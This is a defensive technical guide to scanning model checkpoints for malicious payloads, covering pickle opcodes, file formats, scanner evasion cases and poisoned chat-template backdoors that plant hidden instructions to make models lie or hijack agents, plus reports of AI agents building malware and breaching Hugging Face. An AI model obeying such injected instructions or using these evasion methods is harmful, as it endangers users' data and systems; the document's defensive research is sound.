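# Scanning Model Checkpoints for Malicious Payloads: Open-Source and Commercial Tools for Organisations That Train Their Own Models

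## What a checkpoint contains and why loading one can run code

A model checkpoint is one or more files that hold a machine-learning model as it was at one point in its training. Training a large model can take weeks, and the machines sometimes fail, so the training program saves a checkpoint periodically and resumes from the last one after a crash. The final checkpoint of a run is the finished model. Many organisations that train models start from somebody else's checkpoint, often one from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, and continue training it on their own data.

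Attackers can put a payload in a checkpoint. A payload is harmful content, such as code that runs when somebody opens the file, data hidden among the numbers, or misbehaviour trained into the model. Checkpoint scanners look for payloads before anyone uses the file. Some are open source and some are commercial. Most were built mainly to address one weakness in Python, whose usual way of saving an object produces a small program.

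### What a training run saves

A checkpoint consists mostly of weights, the numbers the model has learned. They are stored in arrays called tensors, each with a name and a shape. PyTorch, the most popular library for training models, can gather these tensors into a "state dict", a Python dictionary that pairs each name with its tensor. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026) recommends saving that dictionary instead of the whole model object.

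Weights and a description of the architecture are enough to use a model, but resuming a training run also requires the state of the optimiser, the part of the training program that decides how far to move each weight. The common Adam optimiser keeps two running averages for every weight, so its state can be larger than the model. The random-number state lets a resumed run shuffle its data exactly as the interrupted run would have. A checkpoint also contains settings such as the learning rate and number of layers, the tokenizer that cuts text into the pieces a language model reads, and sometimes Python code for model designs that the standard libraries do not support.

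Several of these are not arrays of numbers, and Python programmers tend to save such items with pickle, the format built into the language. A common example is `training_args.bin`, a pickle that Hugging Face's transformers library writes automatically (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, *SafePickle*, 2026). A team can therefore keep its weights in a format that holds no code and still have pickles in the same folder, written by its own training runs.

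### Pickle as a stack machine

A pickle file is a list of instructions, called opcodes, that the loader runs to rebuild the saved object. Ohayon and colleagues count 68 different opcodes, most of which do routine things like pushing a number onto the stack. The language has no loops or conditions, so the loader runs each instruction once, in order, until it reaches the STOP opcode.

The unpickler keeps objects in two places while it runs, a stack and a memo. Opcodes put objects on top of the stack and take them off the top. The memo is a numbered store for objects that the program will use again. When the program reaches STOP, the object on top of the stack is the result.

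Python's standard library module *pickletools* can print a file's opcodes without executing them. The rows below are based on such a printout, from a test file in a copy of Python kept by Chromium, Google's open-source browser project. The test object is a harmless list that contains, among other things, the complex number 3+0j and an instance of a small class `C` with two attributes, `foo` = 1 and `bar` = 2. The table leaves out the lines that copy objects to the memo and ignores the half-built list further down the stack.

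| Position | Opcode | What the loader does | Top of the stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | GLOBAL `__builtin__ complex` | imports `complex`, which makes complex numbers | `complex` |
| 42 | BINFLOAT 3.0 | pushes a number | `complex`, 3.0 |
| 51 | BINFLOAT 0.0 | pushes another | `complex`, 3.0, 0.0 |
| 60 | TUPLE2 | packs the top two items into a pair | `complex`, (3.0, 0.0) |
| 63 | REDUCE | calls `complex` with the pair as its arguments | 3+0j |
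| 126 | GLOBAL `__main__ C` | imports the class `C` | `C` |
| 140 | EMPTY_TUPLE | pushes an empty set of arguments | `C`, |
| 141 | NEWOBJ | creates a bare instance of `C` | instance |
| 144 | EMPTY_DICT | pushes an empty dictionary | instance, {} |
| 147–170 | MARK, then four pushes | marks a place, then pushes two names and two values | instance, {}, mark, 'foo', 1, 'bar', 2 |
| 172 | SETITEMS | moves everything above the mark into the dictionary | instance, {foo: 1, bar: 2} |
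| 173 | BUILD | copies the dictionary's entries onto the instance | finished instance |

The risk comes from rows 19 and 63. GLOBAL imports whatever function or class the file names, and REDUCE calls whatever it finds on the stack. Neither checks that the function is related to rebuilding data. Python's standard library contains functions that pass a line of text to the operating system as a command. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives `os.system` as an example. REDUCE would call such a function in the same way as it calls `complex`.

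The attacker also doesn't need to put any code in the file, because pickle stores functions and classes by name only, and Python looks up the body on the machine that loads the file. The harmful part of a checkpoint of many gigabytes can be one name and one short string. Pickle's lack of loops and conditions doesn't prevent harm, since the function that REDUCE calls can do anything Python can do. The call happens during loading, so the command runs even if the load then fails or somebody inspects the resulting model and rejects it.

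Python's developers have long known that loading a pickle can run code. Up to Python 2.2, the loader checked that a function was marked as safe before calling it. They removed the check in version 2.3 because nobody had done the security analysis needed to justify relying on it. The documentation of the *pickle* module now includes the warning "Only unpickle data you trust."

Ohayon and colleagues list six opcodes that can lead to code execution: GLOBAL, REDUCE, and four that create instances of classes (NEWOBJ, NEWOBJ_EX, INST and OBJ). They also point out that an import alone can run code, because Python runs a module's top-level statements when it first imports the module. Their list omits five opcodes that belong on it. If an object has a `__setstate__` method, BUILD calls it with data from the file. EXT1, EXT2 and EXT4, which are rarer, fetch functions and classes by number from a registry.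 Newer pickles use STACK_GLOBAL for their imports, so a scanner that overlooked it would miss them.

In a newer version of the same test object, which uses pickle protocol 4, the program pushes the text 'builtins' and then 'complex', and STACK_GLOBAL takes both off the stack and does the import. The effect is the same, but the name no longer sits next to the opcode, so a tool has to follow the stack to identify what the file imports. The module name has also changed from Python 2's `__builtin__` to `builtins`, and Python's loader accepts either by default. An organisation that trains models should expect both styles in its own storage, because PyTorch's source code has long set protocol 2, which uses GLOBAL, while plain pickle has defaulted to protocol 5 since Python 3.14.

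### Harmless checkpoints make calls too

An import followed by a call is not a sign of attack, because ordinary checkpoints contain them too. The tutorial *03 LOADING TORCH MODEL DETAILS* traces the opcodes in a checkpoint of Llama, Meta's family of openly available language models. The pickle begins with an empty dictionary and the name of the first tensor, `tok_embeddings.weight`. GLOBAL then imports a PyTorch function called `_rebuild_tensor_v2`. BINPERSID, an opcode not in the table above, gives the loading program a reference to data outside the pickle, in this case a separate file of 525,336,576 numbers. The pickle then adds the tensor's shape, 128,256 by 4,096, which multiplies to the same count. Finally, REDUCE calls the rebuilding function with these arguments and puts the resulting tensor on the stack.

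The model has 291 tensors, so even a benign file makes at least 291 calls before it reaches STOP. A scanner that raised an alarm at every REDUCE would flag almost every PyTorch checkpoint. It has to assess a file by the functions it imports, and preferably also by what it does with them.

Ohayon and colleagues are right that saving only the weights carries no danger of this kind, but loading a file that appears to hold only weights can still run code. A state dict saved by PyTorch is still a pickle, so an attacker can put any code in a file that looks like one, and Python's ordinary loader will run it. A restricted loader, which PyTorch has used by default since version 2.6, protects against this by refusing any import outside a fixed list.

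### Three file layouts

Since version 1.6.0, PyTorch has by default saved a checkpoint as an uncompressed ZIP archive, usually with the ending `.pt` or `.pth`. Anyone can open it with ordinary ZIP tools and find these entries:

| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| `data.pkl` | the pickle program, without the tensors' raw numbers |
| `data/0`, `data/1`, … | the raw numbers, one file for each block of memory |
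| `byteorder` | the order of the bytes within each number |
| `version` | a version number for use at loading |

The code risk is in `data.pkl`, which is usually a tiny part of the archive, so a scanner can read all of it quickly even when the archive is hundreds of gigabytes. Not every checkpoint follows this layout. Programmers can still choose the older format, which is not a ZIP archive. Tensors from certain devices, such as those that use Google's XLA compiler, go into the pickle itself, and the `data/` folder may then be missing. A block of memory can also be larger than the tensor that uses it. In PyTorch's own example, saving five numbers from an array of 999 writes all 999 to the file. Numbers that no tensor refers to are therefore not suspicious in themselves, though data can be hidden among them.

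TorchScript, an older PyTorch format for running models outside Python, includes code by design. Debian's *serialization.md*, a copy of the PyTorch developers' notes, shows an archive with a `code/` folder of readable `.py` files and a second pickle, `constants.pkl`.

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a replacement for pickle. Docs.rs' *Crate safetensors* gives the full layout. The first eight bytes hold a number N. The next N bytes are a text header in JSON, a common notation for structured data, which lists each tensor's name, number type, shape, and start and end positions. The rest of the file is raw numbers. The file contains no opcodes and cannot name a function. PyTorch's *Safetensors* says the format caps the header at 100 megabytes so that a malformed file cannot exhaust the computer's memory.

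A header like this is easy to check. A tensor of 16-bit numbers with shape 1 by 16 by 256 must take up exactly 8,192 bytes, so if its start and end positions differ by any other amount, the file is malformed. A checker can read the header without downloading the weights. The sample script in Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* does this for GPT-2 with two short requests to the server.

Safetensors holds tensors and very little else, so the architecture, the tokenizer and any custom code have to be stored in other files, which need their own checks. Pickle is still widely used because it is convenient. Ohayon and colleagues report more than 1.3 million pickle-based files uploaded to Hugging Face over two recent quarters, compared with about 900,000 in safetensors.

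GGUF, which dates from August 2023, is a format for running language models, often on a user's own computer. A single file contains, in order, a short identifying header, named settings, a description of each tensor, and the weights. The settings include the tokenizer and, in most chat models, a chat template, which is a small script that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. Reading a GGUF file does not involve unpickling, but the program that runs the model will later execute the template.

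### Miss rate and false alarm rate

A scanner can go wrong in two ways, and the rest of the subject leans heavily on the difference. Kellas and colleagues assembled a test set of 84 malicious and 252 harmless pickle checkpoints. Suppose an invented scanner gave these results on it:

| | Scanner flags the file | Scanner passes the file |
|---|---|---|
| **Malicious (84)** | 63 | 21 |
| **Harmless (252)** | 42 | 210 |

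The miss rate is the share of malicious files the scanner fails to flag, 21 out of 84, or 25%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless files it flags, 42 out of 252, or about 17%. Each rate uses only one row of the table, so neither depends on the proportion of malicious files.

The share of alarms that are false differs from the false alarm rate and depends heavily on the proportion of scanned files that are malicious. In the test set, it is 42 out of 105, or 40%. If the same scanner checked 10,000 checkpoints, four of them malicious, it should produce about three genuine alarms and 1,666 false ones. Ohayon and colleagues' figure of about 98% for wrongly flagged files on Hugging Face appears to be this share of alarms. A scanner can reach that figure even with a fairly low false alarm rate if malicious files are rare enough.

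Both rates also depend on what the testers counted as malicious, because finding code in a checkpoint and judging how a model behaves are different tasks. A scanner can determine much of what Python will do while loading the file by reading `data.pkl`. The weights are stored elsewhere in the archive as plain numbers. A trained-in backdoor is harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. It consists only of particular values among those numbers, with no import or opcode to find, so a scanner could catch all 84 malicious files in that test set and still pass every backdoored model. Converting the checkpoint to safetensors removes the pickle but leaves the backdoor intact. Conversely, a file that steals passwords during loading may contain a model that behaves normally.

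## What can be hidden in a checkpoint, and what has been found

Checkpoints can carry other kinds of payload besides harmful pickles and trained-in backdoors. During 2026 researchers found some of these in public models, including in formats that contain no pickle. The most useful way to sort payloads is by when they act. If a payload runs on loading, a scanner has to catch it before anybody opens the file. A payload that needs a user to run a command can sit harmlessly for months in a model registry, the internal store from which teams take approved models.

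### Code that runs on loading

A malicious pickle runs its code when someone loads the file. Several formats outside PyTorch also contain pickles. The best known is joblib, which many people use to save models from scikit-learn, a library for simpler kinds of machine learning. Joblib stores large arrays efficiently and pickles the rest of the object, so loading a stranger's `.joblib` file is as risky as loading a `.pkl`. NumPy, Python's library for arrays, also uses pickle when an array holds Python objects instead of numbers, though its loader has rejected such arrays by default since 2019.

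The code runs with the permissions of whoever opened the file. On a training server, it can often reach the training data, other people's checkpoints, and the cloud keys that many programs keep in environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a case from May 2026 involving two LoRA files, small add-ons that adjust a larger model. When Ali loaded them in a controlled setting, they ran shell commands, collected environment variables, read sensitive files and connected to outside servers. Hugging Face had flagged the repository as unsafe, but anyone could still download it. A warning on a web page does not stop a training script that fetches files by name, so an organisation has to block flagged files itself.

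In January 2025 ReversingLabs, a security company, reported two models on Hugging Face that each contained a reverse shell, a program that connects to the attacker's computer and lets the attacker run commands on the victim's. Picklescan, the open-source tool that Hugging Face used to check pickles, had flagged neither. One likely reason is that the attacker had packed the files as 7z archives instead of the ZIP archives PyTorch uses. The pickles inside also stopped being valid shortly after the payload.

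The researchers tested the effect of the break with two harmless pickles that each wrote a short text file to disk. The pickles differed by one byte, which made one of them invalid just before its end. Python's loader runs each instruction as it reads it, so it wrote the text file in both cases before reporting an error for the broken pickle. Picklescan warned about the valid pickle, but it stopped with an error on the broken one and reported nothing dangerous, because it checked that the whole file was valid before looking for dangerous functions.

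Hugging Face removed the two models within 24 hours and changed Picklescan to handle broken pickles. The models probably harmed nobody, because PyTorch's ordinary loading function cannot open a 7z archive. ReversingLabs thought they looked like a trial of the method. Anyone who runs a scanner should still treat a scan error as a reason to reject the file.

*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, by Ali, describes a similar miss caused by a different archive type. The repository's settings described a model from Alibaba's open Qwen2 family, but the checkpoint contained a reverse shell. The checkpoint used an old PyTorch layout based on TAR archives. According to Ali, the leading scanners expected ZIP archives and either failed on the file or skipped it, while PyTorch could load both types. Every scanner result on the model's page read "No issue" or "Queued".

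Loading a file can also do harm without running any code. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes two ways it got in. One used HDF5, a general format for scientific arrays that the Keras library also uses for checkpoints. An HDF5 file can point to another file on the same machine for its raw numbers. According to Delinea's *Every credential was a read*, the agent submitted files that pointed to the environment variables and source code of the program reading them. The program returned the contents as data, including cloud keys and a database password. The submitted files were datasets, not models, but a scanner that looks only for code would pass an `.h5` checkpoint made the same way.

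### Code that runs with the model

Some formats store the model's computation along with its weights, and an attacker can add a step to that computation that does something other than arithmetic. Public reports of real attacks using this method are much rarer than reports of malicious pickles.

In Keras, the extra step can be a Lambda layer, which lets a developer use any Python function as a layer of the network. Keras saves the function as compiled Python code inside the `.keras` or `.h5` file. The function runs whenever data passes through the layer, and often earlier, because Keras passes placeholder data through many models while rebuilding them. Current versions refuse to load the function unless the user switches off a safe mode, but Keras only extended this protection to older `.h5` files in 2025. A scanner can easily find a Lambda layer, since the file lists each layer's type in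 plain text. It is harder to tell whether the function is malicious, and many harmless models use Lambda layers to rescale their inputs.

TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, has a SavedModel format that records a model's computation as a graph of named operations. Most operations multiply, add or reshape arrays, but others read and write files with the permissions of the program running the model. An added read operation could make the model return a file of passwords as part of its output. An added write operation could replace a script that the machine runs later, which would let the attacker run their own code. The checkpoint contains no Python code in either case, so a scanner has to check the list of operations.

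Developers can also add custom operators to TensorFlow or to ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks. The model file identifies a custom operator by name, but the operator's code is in a separate compiled library. The user has to load that library before the model will work, and it can run code as soon as it loads. If a model scanner skips compiled libraries, only ordinary antivirus software is left to check the most dangerous file in the folder.

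### Code in the files around the weights

Hugging Face's transformers library can run model architectures it does not include, because a repository may supply its own Python files. The `auto_map` entry in `config.json`, the model's settings file, specifies which code to use. Transformers is meant to run this code only if the user has turned on the `trust_remote_code` option. The code then runs before the library reads any weights, so storing the weights in safetensors does not stop it.

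An attacker used this route on 24 November 2026. JFrog, a security company, discovered the attack, and ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes it in detail. A new user published `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`, a fake version of Meta's Llama whose `config.json` pointed to malicious Python files. Two pickles carried the same payload, one of them in PyTorch's older layout, and the chat template contained code meant to break out of the engine that processes it. PyTorch's restricted loader blocks the pickles. Transformers processes templates in a sandbox that blocks the breakout, but some server programs that run models for many users have no such sandbox.

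The payload collected environment variables and any access token for Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across many servers, and uploaded them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. A company watching its network for connections to unfamiliar servers would have seen only traffic to a site that its machine-learning staff use every day.

JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the model. The agent was ARTEX, an automated attack tool running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the payload ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's API key, database password and task list. JFrog learned much of what it knows about the agent from this leak. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

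About five hours later, the same account published `mistral-7b-utterance`, which had no weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine. It drew no warning from Hugging Face. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. But users do download entirely fake models. One of the most popular in a group of fake Qwen2 models that mined cryptocurrency contained no neural network, according to Antipov (2026) in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*.

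For part of 2026, an organisation could be exposed to custom code even if it never switched on `trust_remote_code`. Zafran Security found three serious flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models, which has about seven million downloads a month. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) traces all three to the fact that diffusers checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another. An attacker could therefore get custom code loaded by making the check miss it.

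| Flaw | How the check and the loading came to disagree |
|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44827 | When the user asked for no custom code, the loader turned the empty setting into a file name and ran any file of that name in the repository. The check did not look for that file. |
| CVE-2026-45804 | Diffusers made two requests to the server and checked the settings from the first. An attacker could change the settings before the second, a gap of about 0.3 seconds. |
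| CVE-2026-44513 | Three further variants, one of which avoided the check entirely when the user loaded a model from a local copy. |

The timing attack worked only on a first download, but Zafran pointed out that the owner of a popular repository could still compromise some users by briefly changing the settings. The local-copy variant is a bigger concern for organisations with a model registry, because their staff routinely load local copies. A scanner that read every Python file in the repository could have found the extra code in the first flaw. It could have helped against the timing attack only if the organisation loaded the same copy it had scanned.

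Hugging Face fixed the diffusers flaws in version 0.38.0, released on 1 May, by moving the check to the step that loads the code. In June, Underhill (2026) reported in *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* on a transformers flaw that let malicious models run code. In July, Zafran disclosed a transformers flaw parallel to those in diffusers and said that Hugging Face's security team had acknowledged it.

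Attackers can also ask the user to run a script. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model that included a file called `loader.py`. Running it on Windows installed a program that steals passwords and other data. The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours (The Hacker News, 2026), although the attackers had probably inflated that number. Six more repositories had a similar loader. The report gives the full names of five, and four of those were presented as GGUF models, so a team that had banned pickles might have thought them safe.

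### Poisoned chat templates

Chat templates run before every reply. Most are written in Jinja2, a small language with conditions and loops. In 2024 a researcher showed that llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models, let a template run any Python code. The developers fixed this by running templates in a sandbox that restricts what they can do. A template can still do harm inside the sandbox because it writes part of the model's input.

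In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works on 18 models from seven families. They added fewer than ten lines to each model's template and left the weights unchanged. The new lines check whether the user's latest message contains a chosen phrase. If it does, the template adds a hidden instruction to the start of the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions to the model. Otherwise, the template produces the same text as the original.

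In the main test, the trigger phrase was "please answer precisely" and the hidden instruction told the model to give plausible wrong answers. The researchers asked each model 500 factual questions under four conditions: with the clean or the poisoned template, and with or without the phrase. Average accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the poisoned template was combined with the phrase, and changed by about two percentage points in the other conditions. The mistakes were hard to spot. For example, when a model was asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, it correctly answered "a priest" with the clean template but "a doctor" with the poisoned one.

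Another instruction was for the models to include the attacker's web address in their answers. On average, they included it 90% of the time when they had to show it openly, 81% when they had to put it in a hidden comment, and 67% when they had to encode it. They never included it without the trigger. Results on four programs for running models were within about 5% of each other, as expected, since each program processes the same template before the model starts.

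The consequences are worse when the model controls an agent. Fogel and colleagues ran 3,868 trials on two standard tests of agents. On the first, AgentDojo, the poisoned template got Mistral-8B to carry out the attacker's task in 61% of triggered trials, GPT-OSS-20B in 69% and Qwen3-8B in 19%. In most of the trials where the attack on Qwen3 failed, its reasoning covered only the user's task or ran out of room before finishing, so the researchers do not attribute its lower rate to better judgement.

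They also write that the attack bypassed every defence they tested, which slightly overstates their result. On the second test, one defence cut the attack's success rate on Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its ordinary tasks, which makes that defence impractical. The defences failed because they inspect text from users, web pages or tools, and the attacker's instruction is in the template. In a separate demonstration, a shopping agent sent the buyer's card number and security code to the attacker in all four triggered trials, then completed the purchase as normal.

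Fogel and colleagues uploaded several models with poisoned chat templates to Hugging Face, and its scanners raised no warning. Those scanners look for known malware, unsafe pickles and flaws in binary files, but a template is plain text written in ordinary Jinja2. Comparing a template with the original publisher's version would reveal the added lines. The researchers consider this impractical for a whole platform, because many people change templates for good reasons. But they counted only 3,130 distinct templates in 1.8 million GGUF files, and a single organisation will use a tiny fraction of those, so it could have somebody read each one it uses.

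*BadTemplate (2026)* uses the same method to make chat models misclassify text, again without any training. The problem also extends beyond GGUF to models in safetensors or PyTorch formats, which usually carry their template in `tokenizer_config.json` or `chat_template.jinja`. Organisations that train chat models have another reason to check these files, because training code commonly uses the template to format example conversations. A poisoned template could therefore insert its instruction into the training data, and the new model might keep the behaviour even with a clean template.

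Real attackers were using the method by November 2026. Düzgün (2026) reports in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the Malspark project scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models, with 2,428 downloads between them. The account timdedid had published three of the five. When a user's message contained the words "What is", the template in these three models added a fake system directive for any agent with access to PowerShell, the Windows command line, to download a script and run it in a hidden window. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown. The attack would fail if the model ignored the directive or the agent lacked permission to run commands.

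### Programs that need outside help

The other two models in the Malspark scan came from an account called Mir2k and combined a poisoned template with a hidden Windows trojan. The header of a GGUF file gives the exact position of every tensor, and the usual software for running these models reads only those positions. Mir2k added the trojan after the last tensor, where it did not affect how the model loaded or behaved. Safetensors files cannot carry a program this way, because the loader rejects files with leftover bytes.

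The trojan did nothing until somebody ran it, so the template included an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell. If the user copied and ran that line, it found the model file on the disk, extracted the trojan and started it. The trojan steals passwords saved in browsers, targets cryptocurrency wallets, records keystrokes and webcam footage, and mines cryptocurrency when the computer is idle.

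The attacker uploaded the two models with harmless templates and switched the attack on later. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) gives the dates:

| Date in November 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 | Mir2k creates 14 repositories, 12 of them empty and named after models that people expected soon |
| 22 and 24 | Mir2k uploads two models with the trojan inside and clean templates |
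| 26 | Mir2k replaces both templates, twice; Malspark runs its scan |
| 27 | Düzgün publishes the findings; the two models have 1,488 and 458 downloads |

A team that scanned only the template on 24 November would have approved the model, but anyone who downloaded the latest version two days later would have received the trojan with its trigger. The early copies still contain the trojan without the trigger. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found a copy of a timdedid model still available from Ollama, another site for sharing models.

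Antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the live files. In one model, the attacker had put about half a megabyte of filler after the trojan, so a tool that read only the last few kilobytes would have missed it. In the other, the trojan was compressed, which left no recognisable signature. Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes, as KIberblick notes, and most useful language models are larger. A simple calculation would have exposed both files, because the header records where the last tensor ends and anything substantial after that point is suspect. Malspark's free tool, gguf-radar, performs this check.

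An attacker can also hide a program in the weights themselves by changing the least significant digits of many numbers, as EvilModel showed in 2021. The hidden program likewise needs a second program to extract and run it.

The figure of more than 2,400 victims in the title of Düzgün's article counts downloads, and nobody knows how many computers the trojan infected. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Malspark's scan covered 226,310 repositories with GGUF files, so it found about one malicious repository in 45,000. Protect AI, a company that scans models for Hugging Face, reported a much higher rate. By May 2026 it had examined over four million models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them, or more than one model in a hundred (The Next Web, 2026). Most of these are probably harmless files with unusual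 imports, given that Ohayon and colleagues reported a 98% share of false alarms. The true rate is hard to know, because Malspark's scan would have missed a trained-in backdoor and Protect AI's total does not separate attacks from bad habits.

### Learned behaviour, and what a file scanner can detect

Trained-in backdoors work in any checkpoint format and are cheap to make. According to slabb's *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, the security company ProjectDiscovery put one into a model with seven billion weights for under $50. Used as a coding agent, the model behaved normally until its input contained a particular phrase, then stole credentials.

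The table applies to scanners that can parse the file format and inspect files without loading them. Many scanners handle only some of the cases listed.

| Payload | Where it is | Trigger | Can a file scanner detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle code | `.pt`, `.pth`, `.bin`, `.pkl`, `.joblib` | Opening the file with an ordinary loader | Yes, if it can unpack the archive and read a broken pickle |
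| Reference to a local file | `.h5` | Reading the data | Yes, if it checks where the data is |
| Keras Lambda layer | `.keras`, `.h5` | Rebuilding or running the model | It can find the layer, but may be unable to judge the function |
| File operations | TensorFlow SavedModel | Running the model | Yes, from the list of operations |
| Custom operator | Compiled library beside a TensorFlow or ONNX model | Loading the library or running the model | Only if it also scans the library |
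| Custom model code | Python files named in `config.json` | Loading with `trust_remote_code` on, or a flaw in that safeguard | It can find the code, but has to judge what it does |
| Loader script | `.py`, `.bat` | A user runs it | Often, as ordinary malware |
| Poisoned chat template | GGUF, `tokenizer_config.json`, `chat_template.jinja` | Any message, or one with a chosen phrase | It can read the text, but an attacker can disguise the purpose |
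| Appended program | GGUF | A command from outside the model | Yes, by comparing the file's length with the end of the last tensor |
| Program stored in weights | Any format | A separate program extracts it | Not from the file's structure |
| Trained-in backdoor | Any format | A chosen phrase or pattern in the input | No |

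## Decide which checkpoints to scan and which formats to allow

Most organisations begin by scanning the models their staff download, since nearly all the public cases involve those. But an organisation that trains models writes far more checkpoints than it downloads, and its machines load them automatically whenever a run restarts. It needs to know where its checkpoints come from before it can decide what to scan, and it can make scanning much easier by allowing fewer formats.

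### How a payload gets in

The most obvious route for a malicious payload is a downloaded base model or an adapter such as a LoRA file. Restricting staff to well-known publishers offers only limited protection. Ohayon and colleagues cite earlier work showing that attackers could use leaked access keys to upload files under a trusted company's name, or take over a popular repository.

Some models also load further files that the user did not choose. Kellas and colleagues found that two models from MeloTTS, a text-to-speech library, loaded without trouble but then loaded another pickle when used. A scan of the first file would not have covered the second. If the organisation sends all downloads through its own mirror and scans them there, it will at least see every file that arrives that way.

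Partners often send checkpoints directly, through shared storage or on a disk, so no public site has scanned them. These files are also more likely to be raw training checkpoints than files prepared for release.

The remaining routes start inside the organisation. A malicious Python package on a training server has the same permissions as the training program, so it can add code to every checkpoint the program saves. The attacker already controls that server, but the checkpoints carry the code to other computers, such as evaluation machines, a colleague's laptop or a customer's system. An insider who can write to the checkpoint folder can also add code to the checkpoints, without having to compromise a server first.

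Tampering in storage is easy to overlook. Someone who can change files in shared storage, but cannot log in to the training machines, could alter the latest checkpoint so that those machines run the attacker's code when the job restarts after a crash. ML Flashpoint, Google's library for saving checkpoints quickly, restricts how it reads some checkpoints for this reason. Its code on GitHub lists shared storage and the other machines in a training job as untrusted sources.

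Scanning only downloads would miss all the internal routes, and probably partners' files too. It would also miss any later change to a downloaded model. Signing checkpoints can expose later tampering, but it doesn't help if the compromised machine signs them. The safest time to check a checkpoint is therefore just before loading it, wherever it came from.

### Why training checkpoints look suspicious

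A released model usually needs only a few harmless imports. A training checkpoint can need more, because it has to restore a running program and programmers often save whatever Python objects that program was using. The state of a standard Adam optimiser is mostly tensors and plain numbers, which cause no trouble, but custom optimisers, learning-rate schedules and NumPy's random-number state can all add imports.

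The `training_args.bin` files that transformers writes often cause false alarms. According to Ohayon and colleagues, these files use `getattr`, a Python function that fetches a named part of an object. Scanners flag it because attackers can use it to reach dangerous functions indirectly. The same goes for `functools.partial`, which prepares a function with some of its arguments filled in. A scanner that looks only at names cannot distinguish harmless uses of these functions from malicious ones.

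Kellas and colleagues found pickle files of training arguments alongside fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 on Hugging Face, although the companies that developed these models had released the originals in safetensors.

Custom classes cause a different problem. If a training script defines its own settings class, the pickle imports a name that no scanner's developers have seen. A scanner with an allowlist will reject it, while one with a denylist may pass it without checking what the class does. Libraries that save a whole model as Python objects create many such names. In the PickleBall test set, models from the YOLOv11 image-recognition library used 63 different imports between them, while models from most of the other libraries used three to five.

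### Distributed checkpoints

Large training jobs run many processes across many machines, and each process saves its own part of the model. PyTorch's manual page *Distributed Checkpoint* (2022, last updated July 2026) describes the checkpoint as a folder with at least one file per process, plus a `.metadata` file that records how the parts fit together. The default writer still saves the parts in PyTorch's ordinary pickle-based format, and the loader reads everything other than tensors with `torch.load`, PyTorch's usual loading function.

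The `.metadata` file needs separate attention because the source code of PyTorch 2.7 uses pickle for it, although the manual treats the format as an implementation detail. In an unreviewed report on Hugging Face, one person found that version 2.12.0 still unpickled the file without restriction. Until PyTorch documents otherwise, it is sensible to assume that newer versions do too. According to the manual, every process reads this file during loading, so one altered `.metadata` could run code across the whole job.

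A scanner that selects files by extension may never open `.metadata`, because the name has no ordinary extension and many programs treat files whose names begin with a dot as hidden. A team should test whether its scanner reads this file, and whether it reads every saved item in the much larger files beside it.

ML Flashpoint's developers dealt with the problem by replacing the ordinary unpickler. According to their GitHub summary of the change, the new one accepts only an explicit list of PyTorch's metadata classes and types. This works well because this file has a narrow purpose and should never need anything else.

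PyTorch can also write distributed checkpoints in safetensors. The PyTorch team warned in the blog post introducing the feature that the format's header held less information than `.metadata` and that support for distributed checkpoints was limited. The current manual lists safetensors readers and writers, but a team should test a full save and restart before relying on them.

### Save less and convert the rest

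The easiest measure is to stop saving unnecessary objects, because each one adds an import for somebody to investigate. Besides saving the model as a state dict, as PyTorch recommends, a team can store the learning rate as a number and the settings as JSON text. It can usually delete `training_args.bin`, since the training script supplies its own settings when a run resumes.

Organisations usually convert checkpoints that arrive as pickles to safetensors, but a converter has to read the pickle first, and some converters use an unsafe loader. HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2025) describes this problem in a tool from PyTorch Lightning, a popular training framework. The tool combines the parts of a checkpoint from DeepSpeed, Microsoft's library for training across many processors, into one file. It unpickles its input, so code in a malicious checkpoint runs during the conversion.

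Conversion should therefore happen on a disposable machine with no network access, no cloud keys and nothing else of value. The converter should use PyTorch's restricted weights-only mode if the file can be loaded that way. Once it has written the tensors, staff copy out only the safetensors file and destroy the machine. They then check the file's header against its length, and the tensors' names and shapes against the expected architecture.

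If the converter had to open the original file with an ordinary loader, a payload may have run and changed the weights as the converter wrote them, so the weights in the new file are no more trustworthy than those in the original. Conversion can also fail on a harmless file. Some language models use the same array for input and output embeddings, and the basic safetensors writer rejects tensors that share memory, so the converter has to handle them specially.

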